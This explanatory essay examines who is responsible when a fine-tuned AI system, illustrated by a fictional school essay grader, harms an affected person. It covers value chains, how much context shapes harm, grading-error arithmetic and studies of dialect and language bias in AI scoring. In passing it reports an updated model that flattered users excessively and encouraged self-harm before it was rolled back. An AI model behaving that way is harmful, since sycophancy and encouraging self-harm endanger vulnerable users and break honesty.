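# Who is responsible when a fine-tuned AI model causes harm

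## Who takes part when a foundation model is fine-tuned and put to use?

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. The same model may run a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for writing up medical notes. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. A firm that wants AI for one job therefore usually starts from someone else's model.

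Firms commonly adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that the party who fine-tunes a model may not be the one who first trained it. They add that a model by itself is inert. Somebody has to build it into software before a teacher or a nurse can use it.

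The parties that build, adapt, supply and use an AI system form its value chain. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for the business relationships of 36 large model providers, and from these identified about 9,700 organisations. They call a party upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Many organisations are both. There are also loops, as when data from users are fed back to improve the model they were using, so Cen and colleagues prefer to call the whole a network. A dispute over one harmful output will usually involve only a small part of this network.

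### An essay grader and its figures

In a fictional case, a model provider (a company that builds a foundation model and makes it available to others) releases a model with 70 billion parameters (here, weights). It trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A second company wants to sell software that grades school essays, so it fine-tunes the model with one pass through 100,000 essays that human examiners have already scored, each 500 tokens long. A school district buys the grader. A teacher confirms the grader's scores, and a pupil receives one.

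The fine-tuning set has 50 million tokens, one for every 300,000 in the original training. These tokens came last, and they are the only ones anyone chose to teach the model to score essays, so the ratio doesn't measure how much each party contributed to the pupil's score.

### What each party decides, sees and can change

The model provider decides what goes into the original training, which requests the model should refuse, and the terms on which others may access it. It knows more about the base model than anyone else does, but it may know nothing about the grader. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think upstream developers are unlikely to be able to predict or guard against the risks of every possible modification.

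The fine-tuning company chooses the base model, the essays and the examiners whose scores count as correct. It also decides how to test the grader, what to tell schools about it, and when it is good enough to sell. Fine-tuning can reduce the dangers of the base model or make them worse, according to a report by the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy (NTIA's *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*). But the company did not build the base model, and Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer without enough access to the base model, or information about it, may be unable to find the risks in its own modification. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also warns that some firms selling directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability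 to deal with every risk.

The provider therefore knows the model but not the classroom, while the company has only partial knowledge of both. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want testing to be divided accordingly, with the provider testing the base model under general conditions and publishing the results, and the customising firm testing the adapted model in its intended setting.

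The school district decides whether to buy the grader and, more importantly, how to use its scores, which could serve as practice feedback or determine who gets into an advanced course. The district knows its pupils and hears their complaints. It can stop using the grader, but it cannot look inside it, and it may not know if the version it tried out in September has changed by the time it scores essays in May. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) mentions that providers can alter AI systems without notifying deployers, the EU's legal term for organisations in the district's position.

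The teacher is the only party who can consider the essay, the pupil and the score together, and can overrule the score. But teachers do this one essay at a time, so if the grader marks a certain kind of essay half a point too low across the whole district, no single teacher is likely to notice.

The school and its teachers are the end users. The pupil, who decides nothing, is an affected person, meaning someone affected by the output of a system they did not choose. Allmendinger and colleagues make a similar distinction between "AI subjects", who bear the harm, and "AI actors", the organisations that provide or deploy the system and are the ones who can prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also distinguishes "affected stakeholder" from "user". The distinction is easy to miss because so much discussion of AI safety concerns what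 a chatbot tells its user, whereas in this case the user is unharmed.

Brown argues that, to meet its own legal duties, a deployer needs to know how a system was developed. It also needs a way to report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them. He gives the example of a hospital that uses a tool to check lung X-rays for cancer. The tool's developer bought a voice-recognition model from another firm so that doctors could dictate comments. If that model transcribes a doctor's words wrongly, the fault affecting the patient comes from a company that neither the patient nor the hospital deals with.

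According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single actor in the chain from foundation model to deployed system fully understands how the system works, which is one source of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. The EU's AI Act divides these actors into model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. "Provider" is a technical term in the Act, and a party must meet specific tests to count as one.

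### The provider's servers or a downloaded copy

Much depends on where the model's weights are held. The International AI Safety Report describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models that anyone may download along with their code and training data. Two of these options matter for the essay grader.

Under the first arrangement, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The fine-tuning company uploads its 100,000 essays, the provider's machines do the training, and from then on every essay a pupil writes passes through those machines. This lets the provider check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,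 2026).

The developer can also withdraw a model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the earlier version.

Under the second option, the provider publishes the weights and the company downloads them. OpenAI has also done this, with a model called gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report has more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which will deter casual users, but existing copies keep working, and the developer cannot recall them or make their owners install a fix. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on the model after the download. Developers can try to plant identifying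 marks in the weights to recognise models derived from them later, but making such marks survive further modification is an unsolved problem.

OpenAI also controls how long customers can use the models they fine-tune on its service. Its *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models. OpenAI generally shuts down a fine-tuned version when it shuts down the base model. Customers have no say in this but do get notice, normally at least six months for a generally available model. OpenAI is now closing the fine-tuning service itself. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. A firm that wanted to build an essay grader this way today would have to find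 another host or download a model.

When a provider loses control of its weights, whoever runs the grader still controls it. If the fine-tuning company keeps the grader on its own servers, it has much the same control over the school's use as an API provider would have had over the company's. It can log the scores, repair the grader or switch it off. But monitoring the grader may not reveal the harm. A provider with every essay and score would find nothing odd about a 3 that should have been a 4. Its misuse checks look for people trying to do something bad, but nobody in this case is.

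The chain of participants tends to be longer when a model's weights can be downloaded. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. The International AI Safety Report says it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies such a model for harmful purposes. It does not discuss the case of a firm that modifies one for a legitimate purpose but makes a mistake.

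### How deep the customisation goes

Fine-tuning is only one way to adapt a model to a task. Hacker and Holweg rank the main techniques from least to most extensive. The table below follows their order and adds the essay grader as an example.

| Method | What the customiser does | In an essay grader | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Writes instructions for the unmodified model | "Score this essay from 1 to 6 for organisation" | None |
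| Settings | Adjusts values such as "temperature", which governs how random the output is | A low temperature, so that the same essay gets the same score more often | None |
| Document retrieval | Connects the model to a chosen set of documents that guide its answers | The district's marking guide and some model essays | None |
| Custom GPTs | Combines retrieval and elaborate prompts in a ready-made tool | A marker for one year group that a teacher sets up without writing code | None |
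| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new data or on people's ratings of its answers | The 100,000 scored essays | Changes them, or adds small trained parts |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | A compact grader that runs on the school's own computers | Produces a new model with weights of its own |

The company might fine-tune the model by adjusting all 70 billion parameters, or it might use a cheaper method such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which doesn't retrain the entire network.

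Hacker and Holweg conclude from this ranking that any output is the joint product of the firm that built the model and the firm that customised it, and that the second firm's share grows with the extent of the customising. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but the ranking tracks how deep in the system a change is made, not how much it alters the result. A one-line prompt telling the model to deduct a point for every spelling mistake could shift more scores than a light round of fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg themselves give examples of large effects without any change to the model's weights. They cite research in which redundant wording in a prompt significantly degraded the output, and they describe a maintenance assistant that endangers workers because it retrieves out-of-date manuals.

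Fine-tuning is hard to inspect afterwards, unlike a prompt, which anyone can read, or an old marking guide, which a school can replace. Nobody can open the grader and see how training on 50 million tokens of scored essays changed it.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the pupil's score is too low and the pupil loses a place in an advanced course because of it. Asking who is responsible can mean at least four things, and people in such disputes often switch between these meanings.

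The question may be about causal contribution, which depends only on whose actions helped bring about the result. An examiner who scored some of the 100,000 essays years ago made a causal contribution, despite never having heard of the company.

Moral responsibility also requires, roughly, that a party knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted otherwise. For example, a manager at the fine-tuning company would be open to blame if they saw in a trial that the grader undervalued short, good essays but released it anyway because the school year was about to start.

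Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The head of the school district has to justify the purchase to an elected board, which can dismiss the head. An explanation given to someone who can't impose consequences is only disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues illustrate this with US securities filings, in which listed companies must tell investors about material risks. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to such filings, and the company involved reported the incident itself in 33 cases. Investors can punish a company by selling its shares, but they have little reason to do so over a pupil's grade.

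Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. For example, a court might order the company to pay for the private course that the pupil took instead. Liability and blame often don't coincide. Some product liability rules hold a manufacturer liable even if it took every reasonable care. A teacher who confirmed thirty scores without opening an essay may deserve blame but owe no compensation.

Two other terms are useful, though neither is established. Situated harm depends on the use, the person and the social history around an output as well as on the output itself. Under nested accountability, each party is responsible for its own layer of the work, even after handing that work to the next party.

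*LAAF* (2026) proposes something close to the second idea, a "layered accountability" scheme for applications built on language models. The scheme has four layers: the foundation model, the application around it, human review, and, at the top, governance and redress, where someone has to answer for a harm. The organisation that deploys the system can give orders within its own layers but not to the model provider. It can only choose a different model, negotiate the contract, or rely on whatever duties regulation imposes on the provider. *LAAF* identifies this boundary between deployer and provider as the place where accountability most often fails. The essay grader has two such boundaries, because the school cannot give orders to the fine-tuning company and the company cannot give orders to the model provider. The school may also have no contract with the provider.

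## How can the same output be harmless in one setting and harmful in another?

None of the organisations behind the essay grader can tell from a score alone whether it will harm anyone. A pupil who gets a 3 out of 6 on a practice essay may rewrite a paragraph, but the same score on an admission essay may keep the pupil out of the advanced course.

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, harm is the bad outcome, and risk combines the likelihood of that outcome with its severity. A bottle of bleach is a hazard, and a burn from spilling it is a harm. Some text, such as a graphic description of violence, is harmful simply to read, but other text is harmful only in certain settings. For example, a made-up claim about a politician matters in an answer to a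 voter's question but hardly matters in a novel.

### Three layers of context

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) divides the setting of an output into three layers. Textual context is the length of the passage and whatever precedes it, such as a user's prompt. For example, "They should all be killed" sounds murderous on its own, but not after a sentence about computer experiments with a bug in them. Application context is what the model is for and how it reaches people, including the software around it. Social context covers culture, geography, history and attributes of the users, such as the language they speak.

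We can illustrate what each layer does with one output, "This is not proper English", referring to the sentence "She at work".

The same comment on a person's writing can be harmless or harmful depending on the text around it. If it follows the line "A strict teacher in 1900 would have written", it is part of a history lesson and describes someone else's opinion, but without that line it is a judgment of the writer.

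The effect of the same verdict also depends on where it is used. A proofreading tool shows the remark to an adult who is polishing a job application and asked for this kind of help. The adult can accept the correction or ignore it. A pupil who gets the same remark from an examiner can't ignore it, because it comes with a mark that goes on a record.

The social layer concerns who the writer is and what has happened to people like them. A Danish teenager learning English would probably find the remark curt but useful. In African American English, though, leaving out "is" is a regular grammatical pattern, so a speaker of that variety has not made a mistake. The remark also comes after a long history, which a software firm can add to without knowing about it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, note that Black Americans have faced discrimination in schools and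 workplaces because of how they speak or write. Other communities have similar memories. In the nineteenth century, some teachers in Wales made children who spoke Welsh wear a piece of wood around the neck.

Deleting the remark from every product would not solve the problem. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English an AI system should use in seven situations. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream American English in formal situations such as email, were more open to African American English in text messages, and generally wanted to choose for themselves. The survey covered the language a system writes, not the errors it flags, but it suggests that a proofreader that never flagged "She at work" would let down some of the same people when they wrote a cover letter.

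A user's circumstances, not just their dialect, can affect whether an answer is safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three chatbots to common questions about health and money, then had another AI model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. With no information about the user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the rating model was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, who might be poor, isolated and chronically ill, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the ratings stayed level or rose slightly. The drop came from the profiles, since the answers were identical, but its size is uncertain because the researchers did not validate the ratings against those of human experts.

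### Lost places and demeaning words

Rauh and colleagues define an allocational harm as an unfair distribution of resources, opportunities or services. The pupil's lost place is an example. A representational harm is a negative, stereotyped or demeaning portrayal of someone based on their identity, and the words "not proper English" can be such a portrayal.

Allocational and representational harms can occur separately. A grader that silently gives a 3 instead of a 4 may deprive a pupil of a place without demeaning anyone. The remark about English, on an ungraded exercise, does not immediately deprive the pupil of anything. But Rauh and colleagues observe that representational harms often lead to allocational ones. For instance, a teacher who has read many such remarks about a pupil may not recommend the pupil for the advanced course.

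Polite output can still cause representational harm. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models for feedback on 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils, changing only a single line about the writer, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino". When the line mentioned race, language needs or disability, the models often gave the same essays more praise and less substantive criticism. Earlier research had found the same pattern in teachers, especially White teachers commenting on minority pupils' work.

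A pupil who receives only praise cannot know that a classmate with the same essay would have received useful advice. Rauh and colleagues call this a distributional harm, which appears only when someone looks at many outputs together. An instance harm, such as a slur, is visible in a single output.

Rauh and colleagues surveyed the existing tests of harmful text in 2022 and found none that directly measured unfair allocation. This isn't surprising, since a model in a laboratory isn't being used to decide who gets a place on a course.

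### What a 5% error rate costs

Suppose the grader scores 10,000 essays and gives 500 of them, or 5%, one point too few. If the essays are practice exercises, the errors do little harm. Some pupils will revise a passage that was already good enough. If the errors are random, a pupil who writes 20 exercises a year can expect one score that is too low.

Now suppose the same scores decide an exam with a pass mark of 4. In the table, we assume that the errors fall evenly across the scale and that no essay deserves a 1, since the grader could not mark such an essay any lower.

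| Deserved score | Pupils | Scored one point too low | Result for those pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 50 | Still pass |
| 5 | 2,000 | 100 | Still pass |
| 4 | 3,000 | 150 | Fail, but should have passed |
| 3 | 2,500 | 125 | Would have failed anyway |
| 2 | 1,500 | 75 | Would have failed anyway |

The number of pupils who wrongly fail is the number of essays, times the error rate, times the share of pupils who deserve exactly the pass mark: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 150. The other 350 errors are just as large but change nobody's result. Of these figures, the company that built the grader controls only the error rate. If the district moved the pass mark to 5, wrongful failures would drop to 100 without any change to the software, though many more pupils would then fail correctly.

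The mistakes could be hard to spot. Suppose the grader also gives 5% of essays one point too many, so that 125 pupils who deserved a 3 now pass. Then 5,975 pupils pass when 6,000 should have. A district that checked only the pass rate would see nothing wrong.

Errors may also fall unevenly across groups, though only measurement can show how real graders treat them. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pupils speak a dialect that the grader tends to mark down, they might receive half of the 500 low scores. If 30% of each group deserve exactly a 4, the pass mark, then 75 of the 300 dialect speakers at that mark wrongly fail, or one in four, compared with 75 of the 2,700 other pupils, or one in 36. The overall error rate is still 5%, and the total number of wrongful fails is still 150. The practice exercises also become less harmless, because a dialect speaker who writes 20 of them a year can expect five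 low scores.

### Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how a model will be used. For example, a phishing email that asks the recipient to open an attachment before a deadline can read like an ordinary office email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never receives it, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a property of the model because it is convenient, since a developer would then be liable only if its model failed to be safe.

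Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. This seems right for the grader. Either company can run essays in several dialects through its model and find that it scores some too low, without knowing anything about a particular school. But these tests could not show that 150 pupils will wrongly fail, because that depends on the pass mark.

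Two experiments suggest that giving the model the missing context may not be enough. The district could, for example, add a line to the grader's instructions about its pupils' dialects and what the scores are for. In their second study, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question so that the chatbots could adjust their advice. The gap between the ratings with and without context did not fully close, even when professionals had picked the facts most relevant to safety.

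What counts as safe depends on the setting. A request about alcohol may be unacceptable in one country and ordinary in another, and a journalist may need to write about violence that a general chatbot would avoid. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, which label users' requests safe or unsafe. The researchers gave the judges altered policies that should have changed more than 15% of their labels on one set of requests, but on average the judges changed only 5%. The judges adapted more than twice as well when the researchers gave them the same rules for sorting requests into "1" and "2", with no mention of safety. Apparently the judges struggled because of the boundary between safe and unsafe they had learned in training, rather than because the rules were difficult. Newer models may do better, but a district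 that writes its own policy should not assume that the software applies it.

If harm depends so much on how a model is used, perhaps the law should regulate uses, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The same model can help screen tenants, write children's stories and debug code, and these uses carry very different risks. A rule for all such models therefore tends to rely on technical measures, such as the amount of computing used in training, which are poor guides to harm. Firms can also design around technical rules. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The law did not cover these methods, although their risks may be comparable or greater.

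The essay grader shows that a training-compute threshold is a poor guide to a model's effects in a classroom. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the fictional base model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24, or about a sixteenth of the threshold. A grader built on a model above the threshold might treat pupils more or less fairly than this one.

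Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that regulating uses of AI can be at least as onerous as regulating models, because everyone who uses AI has to comply, and some will give up on AI instead. A school district, for example, has fewer lawyers to help it comply than a model provider does. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, looking at their conduct as a whole. However, their proposal is aimed at new and severe risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and leaves aside narrow systems that perform specific tasks, so it would do little for a pupil with the wrong score.

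### Outputs and capabilities that are dangerous almost anywhere

Some outputs are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and want developers to train models to refuse requests for it. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as another example, but withdrew it because a model has no information about whether the person pictured consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, since people would lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate uses, but they also suggest that the law could require filters against intimate images of real people.

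A harm can therefore depend on context and still be easiest to prevent in the model. Whether prevention is easiest there depends on how much harmless use the developer would have to block along with the harmful use. With the grader, that would be nearly all of it, because a model that refused to give low scores would be useless for marking.

The ability to find weaknesses in software is valuable to the people who repair it, but a single hostile user with that ability may be enough to cause a disaster, and nobody can watch every user. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that if the safeguards failed on a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, an attacker could gain real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure.

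Narayanan and Kapoor were less worried about biological weapons in 2024, because information on pathogens was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. That reasoning weakens as AI helps with more of the steps. Wang and colleagues would allow rules aimed at the technology itself, but only if regulating uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They think biosecurity might meet these conditions. Three US states and the EU already have statutes aimed at the most capable general-purpose models, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

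In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His view fits the examples better than the claim in their title.

### Harms that a provider can foresee

A provider may be able to predict a harm without knowing which product it will occur in. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which almost all of the widely used models they tested handled questions in African American English worse than equivalent questions in standard American English. Tan and colleagues tested four models from two developers and found similar themes in the feedback from all of them, although the exact wording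 varied with the essay topic, especially when the prompt mentioned race or gender. These were older models, and a provider would need to repeat the tests on its current one. If the fault is still there, the provider can expect trouble in a homework tutor, a recruitment tool and an essay grader, even if it doesn't know which firms make them.

The provider could also easily reduce some of these harms by changing the model. If the provider trained it to write "not standard written English" instead of "not proper English", it would give the job applicant the same help without insulting the pupil. The change would affect almost no harmless uses, so the argument for blocking nude images applies here too. The provider can't make a similar fix for the pass mark.

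A provider may know nothing about the grader, but Wang and colleagues reject the idea that upstream providers should be exempt from responsibility for downstream harms, because these companies control the core of the system and have immense market power. A model's general purpose may or may not morally excuse its provider, but it doesn't justify skipping tests for faults that appear in many products.

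### Who knows enough to prevent the harm

The knowledge needed to prevent the 150 wrongful failures is spread across several parties. The fine-tuning company can estimate the error rate by running the grader on essays with reliable scores. The district sets the pass mark and knows from past exams roughly how many pupils are close to it. Teachers know which pupils speak a dialect at home, but the company's test essays may not record this. The provider is best placed to see that complaints about a tutor and a recruitment tool have the same cause. The pupil may not know that software scored the essay. Derczynski and colleagues consider people outside the system especially vulnerable because they may not know that a model has produced text about them.

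Each of these facts is of little use without the others. An error rate of 5% may sound acceptable to a district that has not multiplied it by the number of pupils at its pass mark. A company that doesn't know the pass mark has little reason to check how often a 4 comes out as a 3. To prevent the harm, the parties therefore need to ask for and share information, as well as do their own work properly. If the district tells the company that 4 is the pass mark, the company can test the grader on essays near that score and report the result. The district can then decide whether to have teachers reread every essay that receives a 3. With the figures in the table, teachers would have to read 2,525 essays to find the 150 mistakes.

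## What goes wrong when AI grades essays, and for whom?

The 5% error rate in the last example is hypothetical. Researchers measure real error rates by comparing a grader's scores with human scores for the same essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which agreement between language models and human raters ranged from none to almost perfect. Agreement varies partly because there are several ways to build a grader.

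### From an essay to a score

Every grader needs a rubric, which describes the requirements for each score. In the simplest design, a developer puts the rubric and the essay into a prompt and asks a foundation model for a score. Rangel and Davalos tested 22 models this way. They told each model that it was an expert essay rater and asked for a whole number from 1 to 6 with a short justification. When a reply did not fit the required format, a program searched it for something that looked like a score.

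Fine-tuning a model to grade essays means training it on essays that people have already scored. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes a grader made by fine-tuning Gemma-3-27B on 480 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Each training example consisted of the rubric, the topic, the essay and the human score, such as "3.5". Training made the model more likely to produce that score for that essay. The examples included no reasons for the scores, so the model could learn to rely on any feature that tends to go with high marks, whether or not the rubric mentions it.

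The number a model produces may still not be the pupil's score, because a developer can convert it to match the way human raters use the scale. In one of their tests, Rangel and Davalos calculated

s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39 ln(number of words)

where m is the average score from three models. They then divided s into six bands, with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. All three models gave a 3 to one essay of 610 words. Its s was 3.68, which is above three of the cut-points, so its final score was 4. (The human score was 5.) With this formula, doubling the number of words adds almost a full point to s, even if the models' scores stay the same.

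The company that fine-tunes the model usually chooses the scored essays, the prompt and the cut-points, although a state or district may supply the rubric. If the grader is a model that has only been prompted, not fine-tuned, a teacher can make all of these choices in an afternoon.

### The usual measure of agreement

Researchers mostly report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, which *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) calls the most widely used measure in automated essay scoring. The formula is

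κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that a human scored i and the grader scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if someone randomly shuffled the grader's scores among the essays, and K is the number of score levels. Because the weights are squared, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

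Suppose two graders each score four essays.

| Essay | Human score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Grader A's squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing every human score with every one of A's scores gives an average squared difference of 1.5. The (K − 1)² cancels out, so κ = 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. For Grader B the same calculation gives 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

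Grader B gave every pupil one point too few, yet it has the higher κ. Its κ is also above 0.70, the level Rangel and Davalos say is required for operational use. If the pass mark is 4, Grader A passes the same two pupils as the human rater, while Grader B fails one of them.

κ can also hide a gap between groups. Take the 10,000 fictional pupils of the previous section, 500 of whom received one point too few. If we treat their deserved scores as the human scores, κ is about 0.98, slightly above the best result in the 65 studies. It is 0.98 if the errors are random, and it is still 0.98 if half of them fall on the 1,000 dialect speakers, because nothing in the formula depends on who wrote each essay. Calculating κ for the dialect speakers alone would barely help. If their deserved scores have the same spread as everyone else's, the result is about 0.92, although a quarter of those at the pass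 mark wrongly fail. A more useful figure is the average error with its sign. Dialect speakers receive 0.25 points too few on average, and other pupils 0.03 too few.

Companies often advertise an even less informative measure. The essay-grading company CoGrader announced that 98.3% of its scores for 1,764 answers from the Texas state test were within one point of the official score, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026). In Rangel and Davalos's sample, a program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point 85% of the time, and its κ would be 0. CoGrader's figure is well above that, but a school cannot tell from it how many scores were exactly right or whose were wrong.

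### Prompted and fine-tuned graders

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested GPT-4o on essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. The table shows their overall result beside figures from Gayed and Rangel and Davalos. The TOEFL results are based on three broad bands rather than individual scores, so the safest comparisons are between graders that scored the same collection of essays.

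| Grader | Method | Essays | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in a 2023 study | Prompt | 12,100 from the TOEFL | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Fine-tuned on 480 essays | The same 12,100 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt with three scored examples | 5,592 from US schools | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.2, the best of 18 open-weight models | Prompt | 1,000 from ASAP 2.0, a collection of US school essays | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Prompt | 50 of those 1,000 | 0.75 |
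| Fine-tuned models in earlier work | Fine-tuned | ASAP 2.0 | 0.78–0.80 |
| A second human rater | None | ASAP 2.0 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning seems to help a great deal. Gayed cites a comparison in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat both the ordinary GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. The two TOEFL results are weaker evidence, because Gemma 3 is also a much newer model than GPT-3. The newest proprietary models may now do as well without fine-tuning. Given only a prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 did about as well as a human rater, but the test used only 50 essays, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

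A good result on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Gayed's grader, trained on two essay topics, did about equally well on eight new ones. But Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed 890 published results on short-answer grading and concluded that fine-tuned models transfer poorly between questions. The results may differ because a short answer depends on the facts of one question, whereas most argumentative essays call for the same skills. Hardy also found that a question human raters find easy to score may be hard for a language model, so a company can't use its examiners' experience to predict where its grader will fail.

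For several questions in Hardy's analysis, reliability varied more with the study and the training method than with the model. If essay grading is similar, a company that fine-tunes a model can't blame the base model for a poor result without checking its own work.

### Strong essays, long essays and new versions

All the open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested pushed scores towards the middle. On average, the models gave 4.0 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that the raters had scored 1. The typical model gave a 5 or 6 to only 3% of the 72 essays that human raters had scored that high. A district with a pass mark of 4 might not notice, but if it reserved its advanced course for pupils with a 5 or more, the course would be nearly empty.

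The researchers did no fine-tuning, so this tendency comes from the provider's model. But a company that sells the grader can correct much of it by setting cut-points against human-scored essays, and skipping this step is the company's own choice. Rangel and Davalos set cut-points with 25 such essays, using the three best open-weight models together with essay length, and raised κ to 0.72.

Human raters gave longer essays much higher scores, and the models did so to a lesser extent. The typical model scored the longest fifth of essays 0.78 points lower than the human raters did, and the shortest fifth 0.52 points higher. Scores based on length alone, with cut-points set on 100 essays, agreed with the human raters better (κ = 0.69) than those of any of the open-weight models.

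The models weren't obviously wrong to give length less weight than the examiners did. A longer essay often contains more argument, but *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) interprets a similar result as a human tendency to confuse length with quality. In a different collection, ELLIPSE, the models favoured length more. If a company adds a word count to its formula, its scores will match the examiners' better, but pupils who write short, good essays will lose marks, and others may learn to pad.

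Changing the model can also shift everyone's score. On the same essays, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.04 points below the human average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.28 above it. Newer versions were not always better, as GLM-5.3 agreed with human raters less than GLM-5.2 did. If a company switches models between September and May, pupils may appear to improve when only the software has changed. The company is responsible for the switch if it runs the model itself, but if it relies on a provider's model, the provider can force the switch by withdrawing the old version.

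### First language, dialect and race

Gayed's grader agreed with human raters at a κ of 0.702, just above the usual threshold, on essays by speakers of 11 languages. But within each band of human scores, it gave speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Of the essays that human raters put in the top band, the grader moved 48% of those by Japanese speakers down to the middle band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. Of the essays in the bottom band, it moved up 51% of those by the European-language group and 34% of those by the East Asian group.

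This might not be bias. The top band covers scores from 4 to 5, so the German speakers' essays may have been nearer to 5 and the Japanese speakers' nearer to 4. Gayed could not rule this out because the public data contain only the bands.

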